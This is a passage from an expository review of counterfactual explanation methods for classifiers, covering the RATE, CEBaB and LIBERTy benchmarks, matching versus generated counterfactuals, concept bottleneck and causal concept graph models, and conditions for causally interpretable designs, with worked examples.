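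Reber and colleagues also print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers whose length GPT-4o changed. Averaging over these answers gives an estimated effect of length of 0.019 from one rewrite and 0.002 from RATE. Most of the gap comes from the four answers that were short to begin with. Lengthening them raised the score by 0.029 on average, but shortening them again lowered it by only 0.004.

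One explanation is that GPT-4o tidied the answers as it lengthened them, and the reward model gave tidier answers higher scores. Another is that the shortened versions were still longer than the originals. In one answer, a bare list item about smaller drives had been expanded to say why they suit compact devices, and most of the added text remained after the shortening. If the first explanation is correct, RATE's estimate is right. If the second is correct, RATE underestimates the effect of length. Comparing the word counts of the originals and the shortened versions would settle which it is.

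### An edit that lengthens text in only one direction

RATE's first assumption fails if edits have a side effect in only one direction. Suppose a reward model gives two points for helpfulness and one point for extra words. Suppose also that GPT-4o adds words whenever it makes an answer more helpful, but keeps the length the same when it makes an answer less helpful.

| Original answer | Original score | One rewrite | Two rewrites | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
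|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unhelpful | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The true effect is 2. A single rewrite gives the wrong estimate for unhelpful answers. RATE corrects this error but gives the wrong estimate for helpful answers, because their second rewrite adds words that the first did not have. If half the answers are helpful, both methods give 2.5. If 80% are helpful, RATE does worse, giving 2.8 where a single rewrite gives 2.2.

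One of Reber and colleagues' checks would miss this. They measured the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model while making helpful answers increasingly complex, and RATE's estimate stayed almost constant. But they kept the numbers of helpful and unhelpful answers equal, and with equal numbers the estimate in our example would also stay constant, at 2.5. A stable estimate shows that correlations in the data aren't distorting it, but the rewriting may still be. The tests with vowels and sentiment are stronger evidence because the true effect was approximately known.

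A third rewrite would reveal the problem. It would make the helpful answer in the table unhelpful again but keep the extra words, so the answer would score 1. The second and third versions would then differ by 2 points, whereas the first and second differ by 3. If the side effects were the same in both directions, these differences would be equal on average.

Whether the extra words are an error depends on the instruction. If it defines helpfulness as providing more information, some added length is part of the concept, and 3 may be a better answer than 2.

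### Rejecting faulty edits

We could also inspect every edit and discard the faulty ones before running the explained model on them. For a grey-hair edit, a judge would check that the hair is grey and that age, glasses and the person's identity have not changed. The judge should not see the explained model's output, because they might be tempted to accept edits that give the expected result. Reber and colleagues found it fairly easy to judge rewrites by reading them, but note that this works better for the intended change than for unintended ones, such as a shift in tone.

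Discarding edits can introduce another bias, because the remaining cases may not be typical. In the CelebA results, making the hair grey changed the label from young to old for 58.0% of 519 men and 18.1% of 986 women, or 31.8% overall. Suppose a judge accepted 90% of the edited pictures of men but 30% of those of women, because StarGAN had seen fewer grey-haired women. Even if the label changed at the same rates for the accepted pictures of men and women, the overall figure would rise to 42.5%, because a larger share of the remaining pictures would show men.

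We can correct for this by calculating the result separately for men and women and weighting each by its share of the original group, which gives 31.8% again. The correction fails for any group in which the judge rejects every edit. For those people, the generator can't produce the required picture, and it is better to give no explanation than one based on people whose pictures were easier to edit.

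## How do explanation methods score when the true counterfactual is known?

Inspecting edits one by one can expose faults, but to measure how far an explanation is from the truth, researchers build benchmarks from pairs of inputs, each consisting of an original and its counterfactual. They run the model being explained on both inputs, and the difference between the outputs is the true effect of the concept. Each explanation method then estimates this effect without access to the counterfactual.

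### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built such a benchmark from 2,299 restaurant reviews on OpenTable. They paid online workers to rewrite reviews as if only the food, the service, the ambience or the noise had been different. For example, if a reviewer had praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter, a worker might make the waiter friendly and leave everything else unchanged. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each edit, and in 99% of cases the majority label matched the intended change.

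The explained models predict how many stars a reviewer gave. For an original text x and its counterfactual x′, the true effect is h(x′) − h(x), which is the causal concept effect for a single case. Because h returns a probability for each rating from one to five stars, this effect consists of five numbers, and so does a method's estimate of it. Abraham and colleagues measured the error of an estimate with three distances:

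- Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of numbers. It depends on both the direction and the size of the effects.
- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores size.
- Norm difference compares only the overall sizes, so it ignores direction.

The true effects are effects on the classifier's ratings, which can differ from effects on human ratings. When the service changed from bad to good, human ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, while the ratings from BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues had trained for this task, rose by 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT therefore has to give the effect as 1.42 stars.

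They compared six published methods with a simple baseline called matching. To estimate the effect of better service on one review, matching picks a different customer's review that mentions good service and agrees with the original on food, ambience and noise, then uses it as if it were the counterfactual. Matching did best overall. Only two of the six methods equalled it on any of the three distances, and TCAV, which is based on concept directions, was not one of them.

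The methods did not all have the same information. The baseline had the intended direction of the change in service (better or worse) and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV and two other methods had neither, so their poor scores partly reflect this lack of information. But one method without this information, INLP, still tied for first place on cosine distance. It removes a concept by repeatedly finding and deleting the directions in a model's internal representation that reveal the concept.

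### Making a language model forget a concept

Matching beat CausaLM, among other methods. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) developed CausaLM when text generators were still too weak to write convincing counterfactuals, so they changed the model's internal representation of the text instead.

CausaLM continues training BERT with two additional objectives. One penalises BERT if its representation reveals the concept under study, such as the gender of the person in a sentence. The other trains it to preserve a control concept, such as race, so that removing gender doesn't also remove information correlated with it. CausaLM then trains a new classifier on the altered representation and estimates the effect of the concept as the difference between this classifier's outputs and those of the original.

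To check these estimates, Feder and colleagues generated sentences from templates and swapped names and pronouns. For example, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" became a sentence about Dan. The classifier being explained predicted the person's mood. In data where race was unrelated to mood, the true effect of race on the class probabilities was 0.014, and CausaLM's estimate was 0.046. In data where the two were strongly correlated, the true effect was 0.345, and CausaLM's estimate was 0.332. The estimates from INLP, which has no control concept, were 0.591 and 0.650, respectively.

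CausaLM may have overestimated the small effect because it compares two separately trained classifiers, which would differ slightly even if race didn't matter. CausaLM was much more accurate than INLP on these template sentences, but INLP did better on the restaurant reviews, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

### Letting a language model write the counterfactual

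By 2023, language models could rewrite reviews well enough that explanation methods no longer needed to alter the explained model's internals. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a CEBaB review and keep the confounding aspects fixed. The average error over five explained models was 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the matching baseline and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review with the right value of the changed aspect. Giving ChatGPT three worked examples lowered its error to 0.30, and a much smaller model trained on human-written edits reached 0.28.

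They also proposed a minimum requirement for explanations, called order-faithfulness. If a method ranks one concept change above another, the first change must really have the larger effect. A method can meet this requirement even if its scores are on an arbitrary scale.

Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while methods that use only observed data are not. For any such method, they construct a world with an additional hidden cause in which the data look the same but the order of two effects is reversed. The first result is of limited use because its proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals give the right output on average, and we still need to find out whether a language model's rewrites do.

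### Writing the causal model first

In CEBaB, the "true" counterfactual is one worker's idea of how a customer would have written the review. Another worker might have written it differently, and nobody knows the process that produced the original. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by inventing the process. They write a structural causal model (SCM) themselves, draw concept values from it, and have the language model GPT-4o turn these values into a text. They built three data sets in this way:

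| Data set | Text | Explained model predicts | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | Race, gender, age, seniority, department, licence, years in nursing | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Request for medical advice on a forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement for a job application | One of three grades | Race, gender, age, education, social background, work experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |

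The texts average more than 300 words. The graph for workplace violence comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota, and the other two draw on medical literature and labour statistics.

Each concept has a simple structural function. For example, education in the CV data is

education = round(0.4 · (race + age group + gender) + u)

with the result limited to values from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Race, age group and gender are code numbers, with 0 for women and 1 for men. Suppose an applicant is a woman, her race and age codes add up to 3, and her u is 0.2. The sum is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If we make her a man and keep u, the sum is 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. More education can then change whether the applicant has certificates, and so on through the graph.

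The computer that drew u also recorded it, so nobody has to infer it, and there is exactly one counterfactual set of concept values.

The text needs exogenous variables too. Toker and colleagues give GPT-4o the same template and persona for the original text and its counterfactual. The template sets the structure of the text, and the persona supplies details such as a hobby or a family anecdote. They also set GPT-4o to always generate the most probable next word. If it sampled words at random, the counterfactual could be an entirely different story, and nobody could hold the random choices fixed.

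### What else changes in the text

Thirteen annotators judged samples of the texts. They found 94% of the intended concept values in them, but only 85% in the CV data, and rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility.

Even so, GPT-4o sometimes changes more than the concepts. In one published pair, an applicant's social background changes from low to medium. The original statement mentions perseverance, while the counterfactual describes leading teams, engaging more clients and making brands more visible instead. None of these achievements is a concept in the SCM. If a classifier gives the counterfactual a better grade, the benchmark counts the whole improvement as an effect of social background.

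This is correct by the benchmark's definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the data. But someone who read that social background had raised the grade would probably not think of leading teams.

### The models, the methods and the scores

Toker and colleagues explain five models. They trained three of them on the benchmark's own data: DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5. The other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, received only instructions. The eight explanation methods fall into four families:

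- Generated counterfactuals: another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrites the text with the new concept value. The prompt lists which concepts must stay fixed and which may change as a result.
- Matching: five methods search for similar texts that already have the new value, and average over the three best. They differ in how they define "similar". Two compare predicted concept values, and three compare the representations that an encoder computes from the texts.
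- Linear erasure: a method called LEACE removes all information about a concept that a linear classifier could read from the model's representation.
- Concept attribution: ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a model's performance among the concepts. It describes only the model as a whole and can't explain single cases.

The error distance is the mean of the three distances that CEBaB introduced. Suppose that we change a nurse's gender in one counterfactual and the nurse's department in another, and that the probabilities of the three outcomes change as follows:

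| | No violence | Verbal | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, true effect | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gender, estimate | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Department, true effect | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Department, estimate | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

For gender, the Euclidean distance between truth and estimate is 0.14, the cosine distance is 0.02 and the norm difference is 0.13. These average to an error distance of about 0.10, where zero would be a perfect score.

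Toker and colleagues score order-faithfulness by checking, for each outcome, whether the estimated effects rank two changes in the same order as the true effects. The true effect of changing gender is lower than that of the other change for "no violence" and "verbal" and higher for "physical". The estimated order is correct for "no violence" and "physical" but not for "verbal", so the score is 2/3. A perfect method would score 1, and random guesses would score about 0.5.

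### Matching comes out ahead

These are the averages for explanations of single cases:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
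| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The figures for linear erasure (LEACE) cover only the disease data and the three trained models, because LEACE needs access to a model's internals and because removing a concept makes sense for a symptom but not for a nurse's age. In the full results for the same data and models, generated counterfactuals have an average error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, while matching with the trained encoder has an error of 0.29 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79. Erasure still ranks last, but only slightly behind generation.

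Even the best method ranks concepts in the wrong order in about a quarter of comparisons. For example, when GPT-4o graded job applicants, the three concepts with the largest true effects were work experience, education and race. Matching with the trained encoder listed age in place of race, and generated counterfactuals listed social background. An auditor relying on either method's top three would have missed the influence of race.

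### Why generated counterfactuals won one contest and lost the other

On CEBaB, generated counterfactuals had about half the error of matching, but on LIBERTy, all five forms of matching beat them. Toker and colleagues attribute this reversal to how the two benchmarks produce the correct answer. CEBaB's workers made small edits to an existing review, and a language model asked to rewrite a review does much the same, so a good score may show only that the model edits as people do. In LIBERTy, the correct answer comes from the SCM, and Gemini has never been exposed to data from it.

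An earlier benchmark supports the first part of this explanation. Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 write versions of political tweets as if, for instance, a farmer or a teenager had written them, and then edit these to produce the counterfactuals. ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. So generation again did better than matching when the correct answers were edits, this time by a language model related to ChatGPT. However, matching was also at a disadvantage because it could choose only from tweets about other subjects.

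The second part, that Gemini lacks the SCM, is less convincing. If this were the main problem, generation should do worst where a changed concept affects many others, because Gemini then has to infer all those effects without it. In the disease data, light sensitivity and a blocked nose influence headache, and the other five symptoms influence nothing else in the graph. Yet generation did worst there, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. It did best on workplace violence, where race, gender and age all influence several other concepts.

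Differences in writing may be a better explanation. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch using the concept values, whereas Gemini edits the original text. Even if both texts describe the same symptoms, they may differ in emphasis and wording, which may affect the explained model's output. Having Gemini rewrite texts without changing any concept would show how large this effect is, and comparing two rewrites, as RATE does, might remove part of it.

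On the disease data, generated counterfactuals had an order-faithfulness score of 0.10 for Llama 3.1, far below the 0.5 that guessing would give. One possible reason is that many of Gemini's edits left Llama's output unchanged. When two edits both do this, their estimated effects are equal, which may count as a disagreement whichever change really had the larger effect. Without Llama, the average for generated counterfactuals would be 0.54 instead of 0.49, still well below every form of matching.

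The choice of prompt matters less. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data and used the one that distinguishes confounders from downstream concepts, which they describe as the best. In their published figures, a prompt that lists all the concepts had a slightly lower error, 0.54 instead of 0.57. Matching with the trained encoder had an error of 0.28 for the same models and data, so no choice among these prompts would have changed the result.

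### Does the design favour matching?

Matching has an advantage in LIBERTy because its candidate texts come from the same SCM, kinds of template and writer as the correct answers. Toker and colleagues give this as a reason for matching's consistent results. Gemini has to write its own text without examples.

Some of this advantage could exist in practice, since an employer explaining a CV classifier may have thousands of earlier applications from the same kinds of people. But those applications may not include a close match for an unusual applicant. The eight concepts in the CV data allow 3,456 combinations of values, and Toker and colleagues set aside only 500 texts for the explanation methods. The quality of the candidates can matter more than how a method chooses among them. On CEBaB, the best-performing matching method had an error of 0.52 with ordinary reviews as candidates. When Gat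 and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the error fell to 0.09.

LIBERTy also has no hidden causes that link concepts to one another, so matching can treat two texts as comparable if they agree on every other concept. Real applicants with and without a master's degree may differ in ambition or family support, and matching on the recorded concepts would attribute the effects of those differences to the degree.

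The winning method also has an advantage when the explained model is DeBERTa, because its encoder is a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label. The method's error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, the other matching methods did only somewhat worse, with errors of 0.52 to 0.59. On CV screening with GPT-4o, generated counterfactuals had a lower error than the winning method (0.43 compared with 0.50), although they were slightly worse at ordering the effects. So someone who wants to explain a large commercial model can't infer much from the overall ranking.

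The success of this encoder is also puzzling. An encoder trained to predict a label should place texts with the same label close together. The nearest text with a different gender would then tend to get the same label, so the estimated effect of gender would be too small. This may have happened on CEBaB, where an encoder trained to predict the star rating had an average error of 0.66, the same as choosing at random. Toker and colleagues suggest that their encoder learned representations that give more meaningful matches, but this doesn't explain why similar training failed on CEBaB's restaurant reviews.

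LIBERTy also doesn't include random choice among its methods. On CEBaB, comparison with random choice shows that an error of 0.58 is only a modest achievement. Without that comparison for LIBERTy, we can rank the methods but can't tell whether an error of 0.55 is better than random choice.

### How strongly do the models respond to race, gender and age?

Since LIBERTy contains the true counterfactuals, researchers can also use it to study the explained models directly. Toker and colleagues measured how much each model's class probabilities change in total when a concept changes, and compared this with the effect of the concept on the correct label according to the SCM. These are some of the results:

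| Data set and concept | DeBERTa | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Effect in the SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Violence: gender | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Violence: age | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Violence: department | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| CV: race | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| CV: gender | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CV: age | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
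| CV: education | 1.30 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o respond less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to avoid bias. The figures for age and gender are mostly low, but they don't show that the models treat demographic concepts differently from other concepts. In the violence data, Llama responds weakly to every concept, including the nurse's department, and GPT-4o responds to race more strongly than the SCM would justify.

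In the CV data, GPT-4o's response to education is half as large as the effect in the SCM. Gender influences the correct grade only through education, so a model that gives education less weight will also respond less to a change of gender, even if nobody trained it to ignore gender. A direct test would change an applicant's gender and keep everything else fixed, including education.

Neither model had learned from the benchmark's data, so there was also no reason to expect them to reproduce its effects. Both date from 2024, and newer models may respond quite differently.

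### From a benchmark to a real classifier

Toker and colleagues argue that their SCMs don't have to resemble the real world, because an explanation should describe the model rather than the world. This is a good defence of using invented nurses and patients to compare explanation methods.

Producing counterfactual text for a real applicant requires assumptions that LIBERTy meets by construction. Its exogenous variables are independent, its causal graph is correct, and its prompts for generated counterfactuals correctly state which concepts influence which. A high score shows that a method can work under these conditions, but not that the conditions hold for an employer's applicants.

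A low score is more informative than a high one, provided that the benchmark measures the effect we care about. If a method can't recover an effect when every assumption holds, we have little reason to trust it when some may fail. But CEBaB measures direct effects and LIBERTy measures total effects, so a method could estimate the direct effect correctly and still score badly on LIBERTy.

The employer could build its own benchmark from the concepts in its applications and several SCMs it considers plausible. One SCM could include a hidden cause of both education and work experience, and another could reverse a doubtful arrow. The employer could then give every method the same original graph and see which estimates remain accurate. If a method does well only when that graph is exactly right, the employer would need independent evidence for the graph before relying on the method's explanations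 of real applicants.

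## Can a model be built so that these questions have definite answers?

Most methods so far explain an already trained model. Researchers can also train a model to calculate its output from named concepts. We can then find out what the model would return if the face in an image weren't smiling by changing the model's number for "smile", without using an image generator.

### Concept bottleneck models

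The leaky models described earlier were concept bottleneck models, the standard design of this kind, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One network, g, gives each concept a score, and a second, f, calculates the output from those scores alone:

ẑ = g(x), ŷ = f(ẑ)

For a photograph of a fruit, g might output "red" and "round", and f would then classify the fruit as "apple" or "tomato". Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the output. If g gets a concept wrong, an expert can enter the correct value and have f recalculate the output. We can also enter a value we know to be false to see how much the output depends on that concept.

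Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, object that this ignores how concepts influence one another. In their example, a model calculates an insurance premium from smoking and health conditions. If we change a smoker to a non-smoker, f recalculates the premium with the same health conditions, although someone who had never smoked would probably be healthier. Overwriting a concept therefore gives only its direct effect. A standard bottleneck model has no arrows between concepts, so we can't use it to calculate the total effect.

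Forcing all information through the concepts can also reduce accuracy. In experiments for Feedzai's *DiConStruct* method, an ordinary network detected 63% of fraudulent online purchases at a 5% false-alarm rate, while a bottleneck model detected 47%. On CelebA, however, Dominici and colleagues found a difference of only about half a percentage point. The drop in accuracy depends on how much the concept vocabulary covers, and a model can also avoid it if extra information leaks through the concept scores.

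### Imitating the black box

DiConStruct leaves the black box unchanged and trains a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The surrogate contains a structural causal model (SCM) whose variables include the black box's score. In the causal graph, which comes from experts or a search algorithm, arrows lead into the score but not out of it.

To explain a case, the surrogate first estimates an exogenous variable for each concept from the input. It then works through the graph from causes to effects, calculating each concept's score from its exogenous variable and the scores of its causes. Finally, it calculates its estimate of the black box's score.

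The developers set two requirements for a causally valid explanation:

- Independence: the exogenous variables must be independent of one another, so that no hidden cause influences two concepts.
- Completeness: the concepts with arrows into the black box's score must fully account for it. This requires a sufficient vocabulary and a graph that contains all the necessary arrows.

A penalty encourages independence among the estimated exogenous variables. A separate network is trained to distinguish the estimated sets of these variables from sets whose values have been shuffled between cases, and the penalty rises when it succeeds. Completeness depends on the concepts and graph the user supplies, and the developers acknowledge that many tasks may not meet this requirement.

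Fidelity was one minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the black box's. One black box recognised warblers in photographs of birds, and another detected fraud.

| Surrogate | Fidelity, birds | Fidelity, fraud |
|---|---|---|
| SCM with the same weights for every case | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| SCM with weights that vary by case | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 93.9% | 96.2% |
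| Ordinary network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

Adding the independence penalty lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point. But a surrogate could have high fidelity without distinguishing warblers from other birds, because only about 13% of the birds are warblers. If the black box gave warblers scores near 1 and all other birds scores near 0, a surrogate that always returned 0 would have a fidelity of about 87%.

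The SCM with varying weights even did better than the ordinary network, which doesn't have to use concepts at all. The developers explain that the formula for its weights includes the black box's own score. This makes it possible to imitate the score perfectly with an irrelevant concept. The surrogate calculates its score as

ŷ = σ(b + Σ_j W_j · logit(ẑ_j))

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), σ is the inverse of this function, b is a constant, and W_j is the weight of concept j. Suppose that b is zero and the only concept is a curved beak, which the black box ignores. For one bird, the beak's score is 0.73, so its logit is 1, and the black box's score is 0.9, so its logit is 2.2. With a weight of 2.2, the surrogate returns exactly 0.9. If we then lower the beak's score to 0.27, its logit is −1, and the surrogate's score falls to 0.1. The explanation would attribute a huge effect to a concept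 that has none.

Fidelity doesn't show which graph is right either. For each black box, the developers tried graphs from three search algorithms and a graph with no arrows between concepts. With the same weights for every bird, the graph without arrows gave a fidelity of 93.8%, and the other three gave 92.8% to 94.3%.

Two surrogates can also imitate the same black box well but explain it differently. The developers compared two surrogates of the fraud detector, both with fidelity above 90% and using the graph without arrows. In one, each concept had nearly the same effect on every purchase, while in the other the effects were spread across the whole range from −1 to 1. At least one of them must describe many of the detector's decisions wrongly.

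It is also unclear whether DiConStruct reports a total or a direct effect. The DiConStruct paper calls it a total effect, but the calculation it describes holds all other concept scores fixed, which would make it a direct effect.

The developers measured fidelity on unedited photographs, where a surrogate can match the black box's score by using anything correlated with it. A better test would be to edit the photographs, for example by changing a bird's beak, and compare the two models again.

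### Building the graph into the predictor

Dominici and colleagues avoid imitation by building a causal graph into the model that makes the predictions. In a Causal Concept Graph Model, the output label is a variable alongside the concepts, and any variable can help predict any other. During training, the model learns a weight for each possible arrow between variables. It drops arrows with low weights, and a penalty discourages loops. Once trained, the model uses the image to predict the variables that have no incoming arrows, then follows the arrows to predict the rest.

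Dominici and colleagues tested two versions, one that learned its graph during training and one that received it from a causal search algorithm. The table shows average accuracy over all concepts and the output label. Checkmark is a small artificial numerical dataset, dSprites contains images of simple shapes, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of things such as cats and cars.

| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
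|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 90.2% | 99.5% | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 90.3% | 99.6% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| Causal model, learned graph | 88.2% | 99.4% | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| Causal model, supplied graph | 89.4% | 99.4% | 78.4% | – |

The causal models score at most two percentage points below the black box, and they make better use of corrections than the bottleneck model. The researchers distorted the inputs to cause errors and then corrected some concepts by hand. On CelebA, seven corrections raised the accuracy of the remaining variables by about 15 percentage points. The bottleneck model needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain, because correcting one of its concepts can't change another.

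This is good evidence that the graph is useful for correcting errors, but not that its arrows match causal relations in the world. If lipstick and heavy make-up usually occur together in the photographs, correcting one helps to predict the other, whichever way the arrow points.

In another test, the researchers chose a concept that affects the output through a second concept, then measured how much of its effect remained when they held the second one fixed. None remained in the causal models, compared with 98% in the bottleneck model on CelebA. Both results follow from the designs, because the causal model has no other path from the first concept to the output, while every concept in a bottleneck model acts on the output directly.

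This result may not be enough for a developer who wants to remove the influence of gender from a model. For each concept, the model also computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, and passes a mixture of them along the arrows. These numbers may contain information about gender even when no path leads from the gender variable to the output.

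A test with artificial data suggests that the lists carry a lot of information. The model was 85.0% accurate with all the relevant concepts and 85.5% accurate with only a tenth of them. In that case, a graph of the remaining concepts can't fully explain the model's predictions, although Dominici and colleagues present the result as a strength.

### A graph of the model's reasoning

Dominici and colleagues stress that the graph describes how the model reaches its predictions and need not describe the world. For example, a model might use lung cancer to predict whether someone smokes, and then use smoking to predict a heart attack. Its graph would have an arrow from lung cancer to smoking, although in reality smoking causes lung cancer. The arrow still describes the model correctly, because changing the model's value for lung cancer changes its prediction about smoking.

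Such graphs can differ even in the direction of a link, as they do in the two versions trained on CelebA. The version that learned its own graph predicts lipstick from attractiveness, and attractiveness from heavy make-up, while the version with the supplied graph predicts attractiveness from lipstick. Dominici and colleagues report that training the same model again on the same data can also produce a different graph. They don't consider this a problem, because models can reach the same prediction in different ways and each graph describes its own model.

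The same counterfactual question can therefore have two meanings. In one published example, setting lipstick to "yes" for a person without it also changed the model's predictions for "attractive" and "heavy make-up" to "yes". This shows what the model infers from lipstick, but not what it would have predicted if the person had put on lipstick, because putting on lipstick doesn't apply the rest of the make-up. Answering the second question requires a causal graph of the world.

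De Felice, Casanova Flores and De Santis (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to build such a graph into the predictor. They arrange the concepts according to a model of real causal mechanisms, which their system learns from data and from background knowledge such as scientific papers. They report that this makes the predictor respond better to interventions without reducing accuracy. But even a correct graph doesn't always give a definite answer about an individual.

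### What would make the answer definite?

*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) examines which designs guarantee a definite answer. A design specifies what information the classifier may use, such as the whole photograph or only certain concepts, but not how the classifier uses it. Many models fit each design, where a "model" includes both the classifier and the SCM that generates the concepts and photographs.

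A design is causally interpretable for a question if any two of its models that produce the same observational data also give the same answer. The observational data are how often each combination of concepts, photograph and output occurs. This is the identifiability described earlier, applied to a whole design.

Black-box classifiers, which use the whole photograph, never meet this definition. Hwang and colleagues give an example with a hidden factor that always matches whether a person is smiling. We can think of it as a cheerful mood that shows around the eyes. One classifier labels people attractive if their mouth is smiling and another if their eyes look cheerful, so the two agree on every photograph in the data.

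Suppose both classifiers label a smiling man in a photograph attractive, and that his mood, and so his eyes, would have been the same if he had not smiled. The probability that he would still have been labelled attractive without the smile is 0 under the first classifier and 1 under the second, and the data fit both classifiers.

The proof for black boxes in general splits the answer into two parts. For a black box h, we can write it as

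P(ŷ_a′ = y′ | x) = Σ_x′ P(x_a′ = x′ | x) · I(h(x′) = y′)

where x is the original photograph and the sum runs over all photographs x′ that could have arisen under the intervention do(a = a′). The first factor is the probability that x′ would have arisen, and the second is 1 if the classifier gives it the label y′. Every concept affects the photograph, and observational data don't determine how this particular photograph would have changed. Hwang and colleagues prove that this leaves the answer open whatever the causal graph and whichever concept we change.

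### Two models that answer 0.3 and 0.5

A classifier that uses only concepts can't respond to a hidden mood, but Hwang and colleagues show that its design may still not be causally interpretable. In their example, the concepts are gender, smiling and high cheekbones, and smiling affects whether someone appears to have high cheekbones. The classifier labels a person attractive if they smile, have high cheekbones, or both.

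The photograph again shows a smiling man, this time with high cheekbones. Without the smile, he would keep the label only if his cheekbones still looked high. In the data, 60% of smiling people and 30% of others have high cheekbones. Two SCMs fit these figures. Converted to 100 people, they are:

| When do the cheekbones look high? | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 18 | 30 |
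| Only when smiling | 42 | 30 |
| Only when not smiling | 12 | 0 |
| Never | 28 | 40 |
| Total with high cheekbones if everyone smiles | 60 | 60 |
| Total with high cheekbones if nobody smiles | 30 | 30 |

In the first model, how a person's cheekbones look with a smile is unrelated to how they look without one. In the second, smiling can make cheekbones look high but never stops them from looking high.

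The man has high cheekbones while smiling, so he belongs to one of the first two groups, which together contain 60 people in each model. The probability that he would keep his label without the smile is 18/60, or 0.3, in the first model and 30/60, or 0.5, in the second. Both models use the same classifier, and we know exactly how it works, so the probabilities differ only because the models make different assumptions about how his face would look without the smile.

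### What may the predictor use?

Hwang and colleagues prove a simple criterion for when the answer is definite. Let A be the set of concepts we change and T the set of concepts the classifier uses. The design is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

T ⊆ A ∪ ND(A)

where ND(A) contains the concepts that are not downstream of any concept in A. In other words, the classifier may use the changed concepts and concepts that the change can't affect. For a question about smiling, it may use smiling and gender but not cheekbones.

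The criterion works because, when it is met, we know every value the classifier would receive. The changed concepts have the values we gave them, and the others stay as they were. If a classifier labels people attractive when they smile or are women, it would no longer label the smiling man attractive without his smile, whatever happened to his cheekbones. Total and direct effects also become equal, since the classifier uses nothing that could transmit an indirect effect.

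To apply the criterion, we need to know only which concepts are downstream of the ones we change. We don't need the rest of the graph, and hidden causes may link the concepts. This is much less than the other methods in this area require. If the criterion holds, we can calculate the answer with a closed formula:

P(ŷ_a′ | x) = Σ_t P(ŷ | a′ ∩ T, t ∖ A) · P(t | x)

Here t is a possible combination of values of the concepts in T. To evaluate the formula, we read these concepts from the photograph, replace the ones we want to change, and run the classifier.

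Suppose we want to know how likely the classifier would be to label a smiling person attractive if that person were not smiling. A network that reads concepts gives a probability of 0.9 that the photograph shows a man and 0.1 that it shows a woman. The classifier labels unsmiling men attractive with probability 0.3 and unsmiling women with probability 0.6. The answer is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.33. People already do this when they overwrite a concept in an ordinary bottleneck model. The theorem gives conditions under which the result is also the correct counterfactual.

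### The price in accuracy

The criterion may exclude concepts that would help the classifier. Hwang and colleagues prove that each question, or set of questions, has a unique largest set of permitted concepts, and that this set never grows when we add questions. If we want to ask about every concept in turn, the classifier can use only concepts that have no causes in the graph.

They tested this on BarMNIST, a set of 60,000 images they generated. Each shows a coloured handwritten digit, sometimes with a bar at the top. The three binary concepts are whether the digit is high (5–9) or low (0–4), which of two colours it has, and whether there is a bar. The digit affects whether there is a bar, and high digits usually have one. Each image's label depends on all three concepts, with some random errors.

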